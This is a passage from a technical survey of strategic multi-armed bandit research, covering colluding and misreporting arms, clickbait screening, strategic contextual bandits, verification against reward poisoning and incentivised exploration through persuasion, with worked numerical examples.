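However, the scoring rule penalizes misreporting only slightly. If the arm worth 0.8 claimed to be worth 0.1, it would lose less than one unit of reward in total, while the price would fall by 0.7 in nearly every round. An arm indifferent to such a small loss could deprive the principal of most of its income. In the published 2019 version of the paper, Braverman and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee. There is an algorithm under which each arm has a dominant strategy and the principal earns the second-highest mean per round, minus o(T) in total, in every approximate equilibrium where arms could gain at most o(T) by deviating. The guarantee also holds if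 some or all of the arms pass on everything they receive.

Such a mechanism cannot also have low regret against worst-case rewards, because the collusion theorem would then apply to it. In the four-step version, the principal ignores what the losing arms might offer later. If one of them improved from 0.8 to 2 halfway through, the principal would still collect 0.8 from the winner.

### Why the principal cannot count on more

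The best arm keeps the difference between its own mean and the second-highest mean. Braverman and colleagues prove that no mechanism can guarantee the principal more than the second-highest mean in the worst case, because a valuable arm can always imitate a less valuable one.

Suppose the second arm is worth nothing, the first is worth 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8 per round, and a mechanism guarantees the principal half of the first arm's potential value. Let k be the share of that value that the first arm keeps when it is worth 0.1. Since the principal gets at least half and the arm keeps k, the principal must pick the arm in at least a fraction ½ + k of the rounds. If the arm is worth 0.2, it can hand over the same amounts and be picked just as often. It then keeps what it would have kept at 0.1, plus an extra 0.1 each time it is picked. Averaged over all rounds, that is at least 0.1k + 0.1(½ +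 k), or a share of k + ¼ of its potential value at 0.2.

The arm must therefore keep at least another quarter of its value each time that value doubles. After three doublings it keeps at least three-quarters, so the principal cannot receive half. Guaranteeing the principal a smaller share fails in the same way over a wider range of values. If the second arm has positive value, the same argument applies to the amount by which the first arm's value exceeds the second's.

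This result applies to principals with no useful information about what the arms are worth. A principal that knew the best arm was worth at least 0.9 could refuse to pick any arm that passed on less than that, and receive 0.9 instead of 0.8.

### Arms that cannot pay more than they receive

The four-step mechanism requires the winner to pay the price even in rounds when its own reward is lower. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) studies arms that cannot pay more than the reward they receive. For example, an online shop can hide a sale that an advertisement produced, but it cannot invent one. In this setting, the principal has to estimate each arm's mean from many reports, and the arms can withhold rewards the whole time.

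If the principal tries every arm for a fixed number of rounds n, the bonus needed to keep the arms honest grows in proportion to n. The remaining error in the estimates is about 1/√n and affects every later round. Over T rounds, the total loss is therefore of order n + T/√n. This is smallest when n is about T^(2/3), which makes the loss of order T^(2/3) as well.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues reduce this loss by letting the length of the trial depend on the reports. The principal picks the remaining arms in turn and drops an arm as soon as its average report is clearly below the highest, so an arm that withholds more has less time to do so. When only one arm remains, the principal keeps picking it, but ends the game without paying it a bonus if its reports fall too low. Otherwise, the arm's bonus is the difference between its average report and the second-highest average, multiplied by the number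 of times the principal picked it.

Losing arms receive a bonus of about 16 ln T divided by the gap between their average report and the best one. Suppose an arm's true gap is Δ and it withholds s per pick, so that its reported gap is Δ + s. The principal drops it after at most about 16 ln T/(Δ + s)² picks. What it withholds and its bonus then add up to at most

16 ln T × (Δ + 2s)/(Δ + s)²

which is highest at s = 0. With a million rounds and a gap of 0.1, an honest arm gets a bonus of about 2,210. If it withholds another 0.1 per pick, it saves at most about 550 and its bonus falls to about 1,110.

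Honest reporting is a dominant strategy for every arm, whatever has happened earlier in the game. The principal's regret, measured against the second-highest mean and including the bonuses it pays, is then of order

Σ ln T/Δ₁ₖ + Σ ln T/Δ₂ₖ

where Δ₁ₖ and Δ₂ₖ are the gaps between arm k and the best and second-best arms. The first sum covers every arm but the best, and the second every arm but the top two. The first is the usual cost of finding the best arm. The second comes from having to estimate the second-highest mean accurately, because it determines how much the winner pays. In the worst case, when gaps are very small, regret is of order √(KT ln T), which still grows more slowly than T^(2/3).

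Although the arms report everything, the principal earns less than the highest mean because it refunds the difference to the winner. If the second-best arm withholds rewards despite the incentives, the price falls with its reports. Ben Yahmed and colleagues doubt that adding bonuses to UCB would work as well. Earlier research suggests that truthful mechanisms must separate exploration from exploitation, but UCB mixes the two in each pick.

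### What the arms can see and tell one another

Colluding arms need to know whether they are getting their share. *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins, 2023) considers platforms such as Uber, where workers do not see who gets the other jobs. In its model, an arm also doesn't know how many rounds have passed, so it cannot tell whether it is getting its share.

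The arms also have different aims than in the original game, as each values every pick equally and wants to spend as little effort as possible. Extra effort really does improve performance. If everyone knows the highest performance any arm can reach, and at least two arms can reach it, UCB and ε-greedy have an equilibrium in which the principal earns that level in nearly every round. With enough such arms, the principal does not earn substantially less in any equilibrium. This is consistent with the limit on what a principal can guarantee, since the best and second-best arms are equally good. When nobody knows the top level, Esmaeili and colleagues combine these algorithms with a second-price auction. If arms behave irrationally, the principal still earns at least about as much as the best honest arm produces on average.

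Hiding this information may not help if the arms can communicate. In the 2024 paper, Ben Yahmed and colleagues connect the arms in a network and let each one repeatedly average its information with that of its neighbours before making an offer. The errors in the arms' estimates of the principal's probabilities shrink by a constant factor with each exchange, so the estimates are soon accurate enough for the arms to share the market. The principal's income is again at most of order √(KTδ). Ben Yahmed and colleagues argue that an arm gains nothing substantial by lying to its neighbours, because a lie either leaves the division of picks roughly unchanged or sets off competition. The result assumes that information can travel between any two arms and that all arms update at the same time.

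Arms that can also pay one another could undermine the four-step auction. The arm worth 1 could pay the arm worth 0.8 to claim a value of 0.1. Over a million rounds, the first arm would save about 700,000 and the second would give up less than one unit of reward, so a small part of the savings would be enough to compensate it. Dominant strategies do not prevent this deal, because they only rule out gains for an arm that deviates alone.

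## Checking a manipulable signal against one that agents cannot fake

Sometimes a principal also has a signal that agents cannot alter. A misleading thumbnail can bring a video more clicks, but it does not make the video better to watch. A platform that observes clicks and viewers' reactions afterwards can compare the two and drop videos that attract more clicks than their content justifies. The prospect of losing all future recommendations discourages exaggeration. This approach needs neither the limit on agents' budgets that the guarantee of Feng and colleagues requires nor the bonuses used to remedy withheld rewards.

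### Why knowing the best arm is not enough

Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, call their model the strategic click-bandit. The platform announces its algorithm, and each arm then chooses a title, photo or description. This choice is fixed for all T rounds and determines the arm's click rate s, the probability that a user who sees the item clicks on it. After a click, the platform observes a reward with mean m, which the arm cannot change. Each arm wants as many clicks as possible. At the start, the platform knows neither s nor m for any arm.

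The platform likes clicks on good items but dislikes descriptions that are out of proportion to what users get. In the paper's main example, its payoff from recommending an item is

u = sm − 5(s − m)²

For a given m, the platform's payoff per round is highest when the click rate s is 1.1m. Suppose the best arm has m = 0.8 and its only rival has m = 0.7. If the best arm chooses s = 0.88, the platform's payoff is 0.672 per round. If it chooses s = 1 instead, the payoff is 0.600, which is 0.072 less.

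That loss occurs even if the platform knows every m from the start and always recommends the arm with the highest m. That arm is then guaranteed every recommendation, so it sets s = 1 to turn each one into a click. Over a million rounds, the platform loses 72,000.

The result is the same if the platform also knows the click rates and always chooses the arm with the highest u. The rival can offer at most 0.5145, so the best arm still wins with s = 1. A closer rival with m = 0.78 could offer 0.639, and the best arm would have to reduce its click rate to about 0.96 to stay ahead, but the platform would still lose 0.033 per round. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that both rules have linear strategic regret in every equilibrium if one arm is strictly best and the platform wants it to have a click rate below 1. Strategic regret is measured against the best arm at the click rate the platform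 wants.

### Screening out exaggerated click rates

Their algorithm, UCB-S, adds a screening test to UCB. For each arm it keeps two confidence intervals:

click rate: observed average ± √(2 ln T / n)

value after a click: observed average ± √(2 ln T / c)

where n is the number of times the platform has recommended the arm and c the number of clicks. In each round, UCB-S recommends the remaining arm with the highest upper limit for m, so a high click rate does not improve an arm's ranking. It then works out which click rates it would want for the values of m inside the arm's interval. If the whole click-rate interval lies above or below that range, it never recommends the arm again. If it has removed every arm, it recommends all of them at random.

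Suppose the best arm sets s = 1 in a game of a million rounds. After about 8,500 recommendations, its click rate is almost certainly at least 0.943 and its value at most 0.857. The platform wants a click rate of at most 0.943 for such a value, so it removes the arm. The arm ends up with about 8,500 clicks, but could have had almost 880,000 by setting s = 0.88.

The platform can make this threat before it knows any arm's value, because the test only requires knowing which click rate the platform wants for each possible value. Early on, the intervals are too wide for any arm to fail. With probability at least 1 − 1/T², an arm that chooses exactly the desired rate never fails. If an arm exaggerates, evidence against it should accumulate over time.

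Arms can still exploit the remaining uncertainty. Detecting a click rate that is δ too high takes on the order of ln T/δ² recommendations. An arm tied for best can expect at least about T/K recommendations if it is not eliminated, so it will not risk a δ much larger than √(K ln T / T). In the example, the best arm's click rate can exceed 0.88 by only about 0.011 if the arm is to last all million rounds. The platform then loses 0.0007 per round instead of 0.072.

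An inferior arm has less to lose by inflating its click rate. The arm worth 0.7 gets only about 2,500 clicks before the platform has learned enough to prefer the other one. In that time, it can set a click rate of about 0.99, far above the desired 0.77, without failing the test. This does little damage because the platform rarely recommends that arm.

An inferior arm does not gain clicks by choosing a very low click rate to delay the platform's discovery of its true value. Without a click, the estimates of m stay the same and UCB-S recommends the same arm again. A low rate therefore delays the arm's clicks and gives the platform more data on the click rate.

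Kleine Buening and colleagues add up these losses and show that, for a broad class of payoff functions, regret is at most of order √(KT ln T) in every equilibrium. They also prove that no mechanism can guarantee regret below order √(KT) in general. The lower bound uses the payoff u = sm, under which the platform and the arms both want high click rates. It therefore reflects the ordinary regret from learning which arm is best, and strategic arms add at most a logarithmic factor to it in the worst case.

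These guarantees cover arms that act alone. If both arms in the example set s = 1, the platform soon removes both and then recommends them at random, so each gets about 500,000 clicks. Either arm would do better by switching to an honest rate and collecting nearly all the recommendations. But when both set s = 1, they get a million clicks in total instead of about 890,000, so the rival could pay the best arm to set s = 1 too.

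The simulations had four arms, with values from 0.675 to 0.75, and 20 epochs of 50,000 rounds each. All arms started with s = 1, and after each epoch they adjusted their click rates in the direction that would bring more clicks. Under UCB-S, the best arm settled close to the desired rate, and the others stayed above theirs, with worse arms further above. Regret was initially higher than under ordinary UCB, because the platform removed every arm and then chose at random, but it later fell substantially. Under ordinary UCB, click rates stayed near 1 and regret stayed high. The arms started afresh in each epoch, so they could learn from being removed. Whether UCB-S also works when arms can change their click rates during the game is an open question.

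### Sellers who misreport what they offer

*Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024) studies a platform that picks one of K sellers for each arriving user. Each seller's offer has d features, such as its price or how well it suits that user. Only the seller sees the true features, and it can report whatever it likes. The platform's expected reward is still a weighted sum of the true features, with the same weights for all sellers.

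A platform that believes the reports has linear regret even if it knows the weights. In the only equilibrium, every seller always reports the most attractive features possible, and the platform can do no better than choose at random.

To prevent this, the platform can compare what a seller promised with what it delivered. If the weights are known, each report implies an expected reward. The platform permanently removes a seller when

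total reward implied by its reports > total observed reward + 2√(n ln T)

where both totals cover the n rounds in which the platform picked that seller. The last term allows for bad luck, and an honest seller has a probability of at most 1/T² of ever failing the test. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the rule a grim trigger, after a strategy in repeated games that answers a single betrayal by ending cooperation for good.

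The allowance also limits what a seller can gain by lying. Suppose the platform picks a seller in 500,000 of a million rounds, which makes the allowance about 5,300. If the best offer in each round is at least 0.1 better than any other, the seller must overstate its own offer by at least 0.1 to take a round from an honest, better rival. It can therefore take at most about 53,000 rounds. That gain is substantial, but as a share of all T rounds it shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, apart from a logarithmic factor, so honesty is an approximate equilibrium.

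Exact honesty is possible when rewards contain no noise and the platform knows the weights. A single mismatch between the reward a seller's report predicts and the reward observed proves that the seller lied. The platform removes liars at once and assigns the last K + 1 rounds uniformly at random among the remaining sellers. A liar gains at most one extra round but loses the final phase, from which an honest seller can expect more than one round. When rewards are noisy, the platform cannot detect a single lie, and Kleine Buening and colleagues conjecture that no algorithm can combine exact honesty with sublinear regret in that case.

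### When the platform does not know the weights

It may be impossible to estimate the true weights from misreported features, because a seller can change its features in ways that bias the estimate but leave the reward they imply the same. The algorithm for this case, OptGTM, therefore fits separate weights to each seller's own reports and rewards, and checks only whether the reports predict that seller's rewards. For each pick, the test uses a cautious prediction based on the weights estimated at the time. The latest weights would be useless here, because the platform has just fitted them to make predictions and rewards agree.

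In simulations with five sellers and five features, OptGTM's regret barely changed over 20 epochs as the sellers learned to manipulate. The sellers misreported their features, but this had little effect on whom OptGTM picked. LinUCB, the standard version of UCB for this setting, did better than OptGTM while everyone was honest but ended up almost as bad as random choice.

*COBRA* (Verma, Saha et al., 2025) pools the data from all sellers, which lowers regret when everyone is honest. To test a seller, it predicts that seller's rewards with weights fitted to the other sellers' data, so the seller cannot influence the standard by which the platform judges it.

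Other sellers' false reports can make an honest seller look worse than it is. Suppose the reward equals a single feature, and an honest seller worth 0.6 competes with two sellers worth 0.5 that both report 1. In the pooled data, a feature of 1 goes with a reward of 0.5, so the honest seller's report of 0.6 predicts a reward of only 0.3, and the platform never picks that seller. Each liar passes the test because the other liar's data also predict a reward of 0.5. OptGTM would estimate each seller separately and identify the honest one as the best.

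The table compares the guarantees, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Most a seller can gain by lying if the others are honest | Regret if all are honest | Regret in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger, weights known | √T | 1/T | K²√(KT) |
| OptGTM | d√(KT) | d√(KT) | dK²√(KT) |
| COBRA | d√T | d√T | d√T + √(KT) |

COBRA's last entry is not comparable to OptGTM's, though it looks much better, because Verma and colleagues measure regret against the best seller still in the game. This leaves out the loss from having removed a better seller, which produces the factor K² in the other bounds. Their analysis also assumes that sellers do not collude and that the algorithm's optimistic estimates remain valid when several sellers lie. The second assumption fails in the example above. In their experiments, COBRA had lower regret than OptGTM, but the simulated sellers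 overstated their offers by random amounts and did not respond to the algorithm.

The bounds with K² are weak for more than a few sellers. With ten sellers and a million rounds, K²√(KT) is about 316,000, and the logarithmic factor raises the bound above the number of rounds. Kleine Buening and colleagues suspect that the true regret grows only with √K.

All three guarantees for arbitrary equilibria also assume that sellers never make an offer look worse than it is. A variant of an example in *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* shows that understating can be profitable. Seller A's offer is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability in each round, and seller B's is always worth 0.25. Rewards are always 0 or 1. If A reports 0.5 every time, its rewards look exactly like those of an honest seller whose offers are always worth 0.5. A platform with low regret must nearly always pick that honest seller,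 so it must nearly always pick A too. It then loses 0.25 in about half the rounds, when A's offer is worth 0.

### Choosing whom to test

An employer that interviews applicants and then hires one cares about the final choice, not the regret accumulated during the interviews. In *MESHA*, Li and Zhong (2026) study this problem with K candidates, T interviews and candidates who misreport their features to get the job. Their algorithm interviews all remaining candidates equally often, removes any whose reports fail a consistency test, keeps the better half and repeats until one is left.

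Rivals can exploit efficient methods that use reported features to decide whose interviews would be most informative. This is a reason to interview everyone equally often, though doing so may seem wasteful. In a simplified version of Li and Zhong's example, the best candidate is worth 0.5 and honestly reports the features (1/2, 1/6). Two rivals worth 0.45 report (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). Because the best candidate's features are a weighted sum of the rivals', an efficient design interviews only the rivals and infers the best candidate's worth from the results. It estimates a weight of 0.5 for each feature and concludes that the best candidate is worth 0.33. Both rivals pass the consistency test because their interview results exactly match the values predicted by these weights.

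In equilibrium, every candidate stays close enough to the truth to pass MESHA's test, since failing it means losing all chance of the job. Li and Zhong prove that the probability of hiring someone worse than the best by ζ or more then falls exponentially with T. But the theorem applies only when ζ is at least

12d √(K log₂ K) ln(1 + T) / √T

With eight candidates, three features and a million interviews, this is 2.4, which is more than the largest possible difference between two candidates in the model, 2. The experiments are more encouraging. With the same numbers of candidates and features, MESHA's failure rate fell from 18.8% with 60 interviews to 5.6% with 800. Efficient designs failed almost every time as T grew, with or without a consistency test. The experiments used reports built around this kind of attack, so they do not show how candidates would behave in equilibrium.

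Li and Zhong also object that the proof for OptGTM assumes some set of weights makes each seller's reports match its true values exactly, in which case every seller would pass the test anyway. One of their own theorems allows a limited mismatch.

### Where the check fails

Removing a good arm also hurts the principal. This rarely happens to honest arms in the models, but the click model requires an arm to hit a precise target, and a real seller may not know its own value or fully control its click rate. Suppose the best arm in the earlier example aims for 0.88 and gets 0.91. The platform loses only 0.0045 per round from this error, yet UCB-S removes the arm after about 142,000 recommendations. The platform must then rely on the arm worth 0.7 and loses 0.1575 in each remaining round, even if that arm is honest. Over a million rounds, this adds up to about 135,000, nearly twice what the platform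 would have lost by ignoring incentives.

An honest signal can also be expensive, as when a review site sends out inspectors or a company audits an AI system's outputs. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) ask how often a principal must verify a reward when an outside attacker can alter every unverified one. On average, about ln T checks are enough to restore regret of order ln T, and no algorithm can achieve that regret with a lower order of checks. This result assumes that the principal can make more checks when it needs them. If the number of checks is capped in advance, and the cap grows more slowly than T, no algorithm can fully recover from an attacker with an unlimited budget.

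If agents can manipulate the second signal too, comparing the two no longer protects the principal. Li and Zhong leave manipulable rewards as an open problem. In the click-bandit, suppose the arm worth 0.7 pays for favourable reviews that raise its observed value to 0.9 and sets its click rate to 0.99. The two signals then agree perfectly, so the arm passes every test and outranks the arm worth 0.8. The platform believes it is earning 0.85 per round but actually earns 0.27.

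## Recommendations that agents are free to ignore

The regret guarantees so far assume that visitors eat wherever the site sends them, but visitors are free to ignore its advice. Research on incentivised exploration examines how a principal, such as the site, can get self-interested agents to try uncertain options without paying them. The site's advantage is that it has seen the results of many visits, while each visitor knows only what the site tells them.

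### Why publishing everything fails

Suppose an established restaurant, A, is worth 0.7 or 0.3 with equal probability, so a visit is worth 0.5 on average. A new restaurant, B, is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.4. Visitors know these odds, and a single visit reveals to the site what a restaurant is worth.

The first visitor chooses A. If the site publishes the result, the second visitor tries B when A turns out to be worth 0.3. When A is worth 0.7, nobody tries B, although B is better with probability 0.4. Full disclosure therefore loses 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06 per visitor on average, or about 60,000 over a million visitors.

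The problem remains when the quality of visits varies. Slivkins (2024) proves in *Exploration and Persuasion* that, under full disclosure, the probability that nobody ever tries B is at least the difference between the two prior averages. Under mild conditions, regret is then linear.

### Hiding exploration among good recommendations

The site can do better by sending each visitor a recommendation and nothing else. It recommends B to the second visitor whenever A is worth 0.3, and also one time in three when A is worth 0.7. The visitor can't tell these cases apart. B is better by 0.1 on average in the first case and worse by 0.3 in the second, so the expected gain from obeying is

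0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × ⅓ × 0.3 = 0

and the visitor has no reason to disobey. The second visitor now tries B with probability 2/3, compared with 1/2 under full disclosure. Slivkins proves that no messages of any kind could raise this probability further.

By the third visit, the site may have more evidence in favor of B. It recommends B if the evidence shows that B is better or if nobody has tried B yet.

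| When the site recommends B to the third visitor | Probability | Average gain over A |
|---|---|---|
| A is worth 0.3 and B is worth 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| A is worth 0.7 and an earlier visitor found that B is worth 1 | 0.067 | 0.3 |
| A is worth 0.7 and nobody has tried B | 0.333 | −0.3 |

The gains, weighted by their probabilities, add up to 0.06, so the third visitor follows the recommendation. From the fourth visitor on, the site knows both values and recommends the better restaurant. The total expected loss is 0.54, however many visitors there are.

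Recommendations of A need no separate check. Visitors prefer A without any advice, so if a recommendation of B persuades them to switch, a recommendation of A can only confirm their preference.

Kremer, Mansour and Perry introduced this problem in 2014 and found the best policy for two options with fixed rewards. For rewards that vary, they gave a preliminary result with regret of about T^(2/3). *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) reduced this to about √T by adapting the amount of exploration to what the site has learned.

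Their basic method first collects observations of A. It then divides visitors into groups of L, sends one randomly chosen member of each group to B, and sends the others to whichever restaurant looks better. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the prior averages of A and B, and let Y be B's expected advantage over A given the observations of A. Visitors obey if L is at least the number of observations behind Y and

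L ≥ 1 + (μ₁ − μ₂) / E[max(Y, 0)]

In the example, Y is 0.1 or −0.3 with equal probability, so the denominator is 0.05 and L is 3, which matches the one-in-three rate above. The same group size works for the whole game because further observations can only increase the denominator.

The site can also use the exploratory visits to run any bandit algorithm it likes, at the cost of a constant factor in average regret. For a separate algorithm that needs only limited knowledge of the prior, Mansour and colleagues prove that regret with m options is at most

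c + c₀ min{(m/Δ) ln T, √(mT ln T)}

where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best options, c₀ is a universal constant and c depends on what visitors believe beforehand. Apart from c, this is the usual guarantee for a principal that can choose for everyone.

Some beliefs make exploration impossible. If A were worth either 0.7 or 0.5, it would always beat B's average of 0.4. The site would never recommend B because it looked better, so it would have no such recommendations to hide exploration among and could not persuade anyone to try B.

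### The price of incentives

The constant c can be very large when visitors have firm beliefs. Suppose they expect 0.6 from A and 0.5 from B, and their uncertainty about A follows a normal distribution. The table gives the group size L that the formula requires once the site has many observations of A.

| Standard deviation of beliefs about A | Visitors per exploratory visit |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 13 |
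| 0.05 | about 237 |
| 0.025 | about 560,000 |

With a standard deviation of 0.025, A would have to be four standard deviations worse than expected before B looked better. Honest recommendations of B are then so rare that almost no exploration can be hidden among them.

Sellke and Slivkins (2020), in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, study how much performance a principal loses by having to give recommendations that agents are willing to follow. They show that the principal can use what it learns from early exploration to persuade later agents to explore, which greatly reduces the loss in cases like this one. Suppose B is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability and one visit reveals which. If an earlier visitor has tried B with probability p, the site can recommend B when it knows that B is good, which adds 0.5 × 0.4 × p = 0.2p to the next visitor's expected payoff. An exploratory visit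 lowers that payoff by 0.1, so the gain offsets exploring with a further probability of 2p. The probability that somebody has tried B can therefore triple with each visitor, rising from one in 560,000 to 1 after about 13 visitors.

Their algorithm uses this kind of growth when rewards vary and there are many arms. The number of rounds it needs is typically polynomial in the number of arms but exponential in the strength of agents' beliefs, measured by the smallest prior variance. In a common class of priors, a single familiar arm about which agents hold firm beliefs does not cause this exponential dependence, which fits the example. Two such arms among three or more can make the exponential dependence unavoidable.

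Once the site has enough observations of every arm, it can switch to Thompson sampling, which recommends each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the data. Sellke and Slivkins prove that visitors then obey. The number of observations needed per arm is of order

ln(1/δ) / ε²

where ε is the smallest value of E[max(μᵢ − μⱼ, 0)] for any two arms, and δ is the smallest prior probability that any given arm is the best. If the site knew all the values exactly, an arm it recommended would beat any other by at least ε on average. With this many observations, the errors in its estimates are too small to cancel that lead.

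Giving visitors a reason to follow recommendations therefore adds a one-off amount of regret at the start to the usual regret of order √(KT), whereas in earlier work on average regret it multiplied the total. But the site has to fix the time of the switch in advance. If it switched as soon as it had enough data, the timing could reveal what it had found and give visitors a reason to ignore its recommendations.

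These results assume that visitors share a known prior, trust the site to follow its announced policy, and have no other source of information. They also assume that the site observes the true reward of each visit. Sellke and Slivkins do not model the problem of obtaining informative reviews.

### Obedience while the principal is still learning

A platform's goals may also differ from its users' goals. In the earlier example of obedience, a new restaurant was good with probability 0.3 and a visit to a familiar one was worth 0.5. A platform that knows whether each new restaurant is good, and wants as many visits to new restaurants as possible, recommends all the good ones and 3/7 of the bad ones. Users then go to the new restaurant 60% of the time.

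Now suppose that a new restaurant opens in each round and nobody knows what share of these restaurants are good. If the site estimates the share at 0.32 when it is really 0.3, it will recommend 47% of the bad ones instead of 43%, and visitors would do better to ignore its recommendations.

*Learning to Persuade on the Fly* (Zu, Iyer and Xu, 2021) solves this problem by keeping a set of all distributions that fit the data reasonably well and choosing a policy that is obedient under every one of them. In the example, the site uses the lowest plausible share of good restaurants. If that is 0.29, it recommends 41% of the bad ones, and visits to new restaurants fall from 60% to 58.6%. The loss is proportional to the width of the set, which shrinks roughly as 1/√t, so total regret is of order √(T ln T). With high probability, the recommendations are obedient in every round. No algorithm can guarantee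 regret below order √T, even under a much weaker obedience requirement.

A site in this position inspects each restaurant before making a recommendation, so it can always be obedient, under any distribution, by recommending whatever is best for the visitor. In other problems, the principal does not know what is best for the agent. *Sequential Information Design* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent who makes a series of decisions with chance events in between, so the best first step can depend on the unknown probabilities of later events. It proves that no algorithm can be obedient in every round with high probability. *Markov Persuasion Processes* (Bacchiocchi, Stradi and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion for a principal who advises a stream of agents without knowing their payoffs, because the principal has to spend some rounds finding out what they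 like.

Both papers therefore limit total violation instead, the sum of what agents lose by obeying when another action would be better for them. Regret and violation can both be of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, if the principal gets full feedback. In the model of Bacchiocchi and colleagues, full feedback includes the payoffs of the actions agents did not take.

With partial feedback, the principal sees only the results of the actions taken, and it has to choose between lower regret and lower violation. Bacchiocchi and colleagues' algorithm has regret of order T^α and violation of order T^(1−α/2), again up to logarithmic factors, for any α from 1/2 to 1 that the principal chooses. These exponents come from an initial exploration phase of about T^α rounds, which leaves errors of about T^(−α/2) in the estimated payoffs. Over T rounds, these errors add up to T^(1−α/2).

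Over a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, α = 1/2 gives regret of 1,000 and violation of about 31,600. Setting α = 2/3 gives T^(2/3), or 10,000, for both. Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this trade-off. In the model of Bernasconi and colleagues, raising α above 2/3 makes both guarantees worse, because the agent's loss includes the loss from exploration and is of order T^max{α, 1−α/2}.

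Both models assume that agents keep following recommendations while the principal learns. Bacchiocchi and colleagues justify this by noting that agents do not know their own payoffs either, and that the violation per round goes to zero. This justification is more convincing for the average agent than for one who arrives early and suspects the principal is experimenting.

### When the principal misjudges what agents want

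The T^(2/3) bound also relies on the principal's estimates becoming accurate over time. The following derivation, made here, shows what happens if they do not. Let u(a) be an agent's true payoff from action a and û(a) the principal's estimate, and suppose every estimate is within e of the truth. The principal checks that the action it recommends has at least as high an estimated payoff, on average, as any alternative a′. Given that recommendation,

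E[u(a) − u(a′)] ≥ E[û(a) − û(a′)] − 2e ≥ −2e

because the principal may overrate a by e and underrate a′ by e. Recommendations that look obedient are therefore obedient only up to 2e. To restore true obedience, the principal can require an estimated lead of at least 2e for every action it recommends.

Ordinary sampling errors shrink roughly as 1/√t, so the violations they cause add up to order √T. But manipulation can keep the error at e in every round, and the violations can then reach 2eT, which is 100,000 when e = 0.05 and there are a million visitors.

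The damage is smaller under some kinds of manipulation. If restaurants can only inflate their own ratings, by at most e, a margin of e is enough, because inflating an alternative makes the recommended restaurant look worse by comparison. If a restaurant can add at most B to its ratings in total, as in the budget guarantee for UCB, its average rating after n visits is too high by at most B/n. Apart from sampling error, the violations from recommending it total at most about B(1 + ln T).

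A safety margin limits which recommendations the site can make. With e = 0.05, the new restaurants recommended by the site in the example must have an average lead of 0.1. The site can therefore recommend only 2/7 of the bad ones instead of 3/7, and visits to new restaurants fall from 60% to 50%. If two options are closer than the margin and the site has no information that separates them, neither recommendation passes the test.

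### Paying agents to explore

A site can also offer a discount to visitors who try a restaurant with a lower average rating. Mansour and colleagues point out that discounts can attract an unrepresentative group of customers. Discounts may also make ratings more generous, in which case the principal itself corrupts the proxy it learns from.

*Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) analyses this second problem. When UCB selects an arm that does not have the highest average rating, the site pays the visitor the difference between the highest average and that arm's average. A payment of x raises the visitor's rating by f(x), the reward drift. Liu and colleagues assume the drift is zero without a payment, never falls as the payment rises, and grows by at most l for each extra unit paid.

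Under these conditions, regret in true payoff is at most

Σ 8(l + 1)² ln T / Δᵢ

plus a small constant, with the sum running over all inferior arms. Total payments are also of order ln T, and ε-greedy and Thompson sampling have similar guarantees. With two restaurants whose true averages differ by 0.1, a million rounds and l = 0.5, the bounds are about 2,490 for regret and 6,670 for payments. Without drift, the regret bound would be about 1,110.

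The proof works because payments shrink as the site learns. UCB selects an arm with a lower average only if the arm's wider margin makes up the difference, so the payment is at most √(2 ln t / n) after n picks of that arm. The total drift is then at most 2l√(2n ln t). Dividing by n gives an average drift of the same form as UCB's margin, so the site needs only more observations to tell the arms apart despite the drift.

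This proof depends on the assumption that small payments have small effects. If any gift, even a free coffee, raised a visitor's rating by 0.2, the drift would not shrink as payments fell.

### Agents who discount advice or have other sources

Most of these results require agents to work out what a recommendation implies about the principal's data. Some agents may distrust a recommendation that comes without evidence, or suspect that the principal has singled them out for an experiment. In *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018), the site instead shows visitors a subset of past reviews. It decides in advance whose reviews each visitor will see, so it cannot select reviews to favour a particular restaurant.

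In the simplest policy, early visitors are divided into many small groups, and each visitor sees only the reviews from earlier members of the same group. By chance, some groups have a few bad meals at the popular restaurant and try another. Later visitors see all the earlier reviews. The groups have to be independent because if everyone saw the same few early reviews, every group could end up at the same inferior restaurant. This policy has regret of order T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, and a version with several levels of groups achieves the best possible rate for a fixed number of options.

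Visitors don't need to reason about the site's strategy, but their behaviour is still quite restricted. Once they have seen enough reviews of a restaurant, their estimate of its quality must be within 1/(16√n) of the average of the n reviews. For 100 reviews, that margin is about 0.006, while the standard error of an average of 100 yes-or-no ratings is close to 0.05.

Other agents understand a message but give it too little weight. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, model an agent whose belief moves only a fraction α of the way from the prior to what the evidence supports. The principal does not know α. Suppose a merchant initially thinks an order is fraudulent with probability 0.25 and asks for verification if that belief reaches 0.6. The marketplace wants as many verifications as possible. A merchant with α = 0.7 asks for verification only if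 a warning justifies a belief of at least 0.75, so the marketplace can get at most 0.25/0.75, or a third, of all orders verified.

If the marketplace makes its warnings slightly too cautious, so that they justify a belief of 0.78, it still gets verification for 32% of orders. If they justify only 0.74, the merchant ignores every warning. Pan and colleagues' algorithm therefore starts with very cautious warnings and relaxes them in small steps until one fails. After each failure, it returns to the last level that worked and shrinks the step size by squaring it. Starting from 1/2, five squarings bring the step size below one in a million. Regret is of order log log T, which is the best possible. This slow growth depends on a stable bias that follows the assumed formula, since every response then provides clear information about α.

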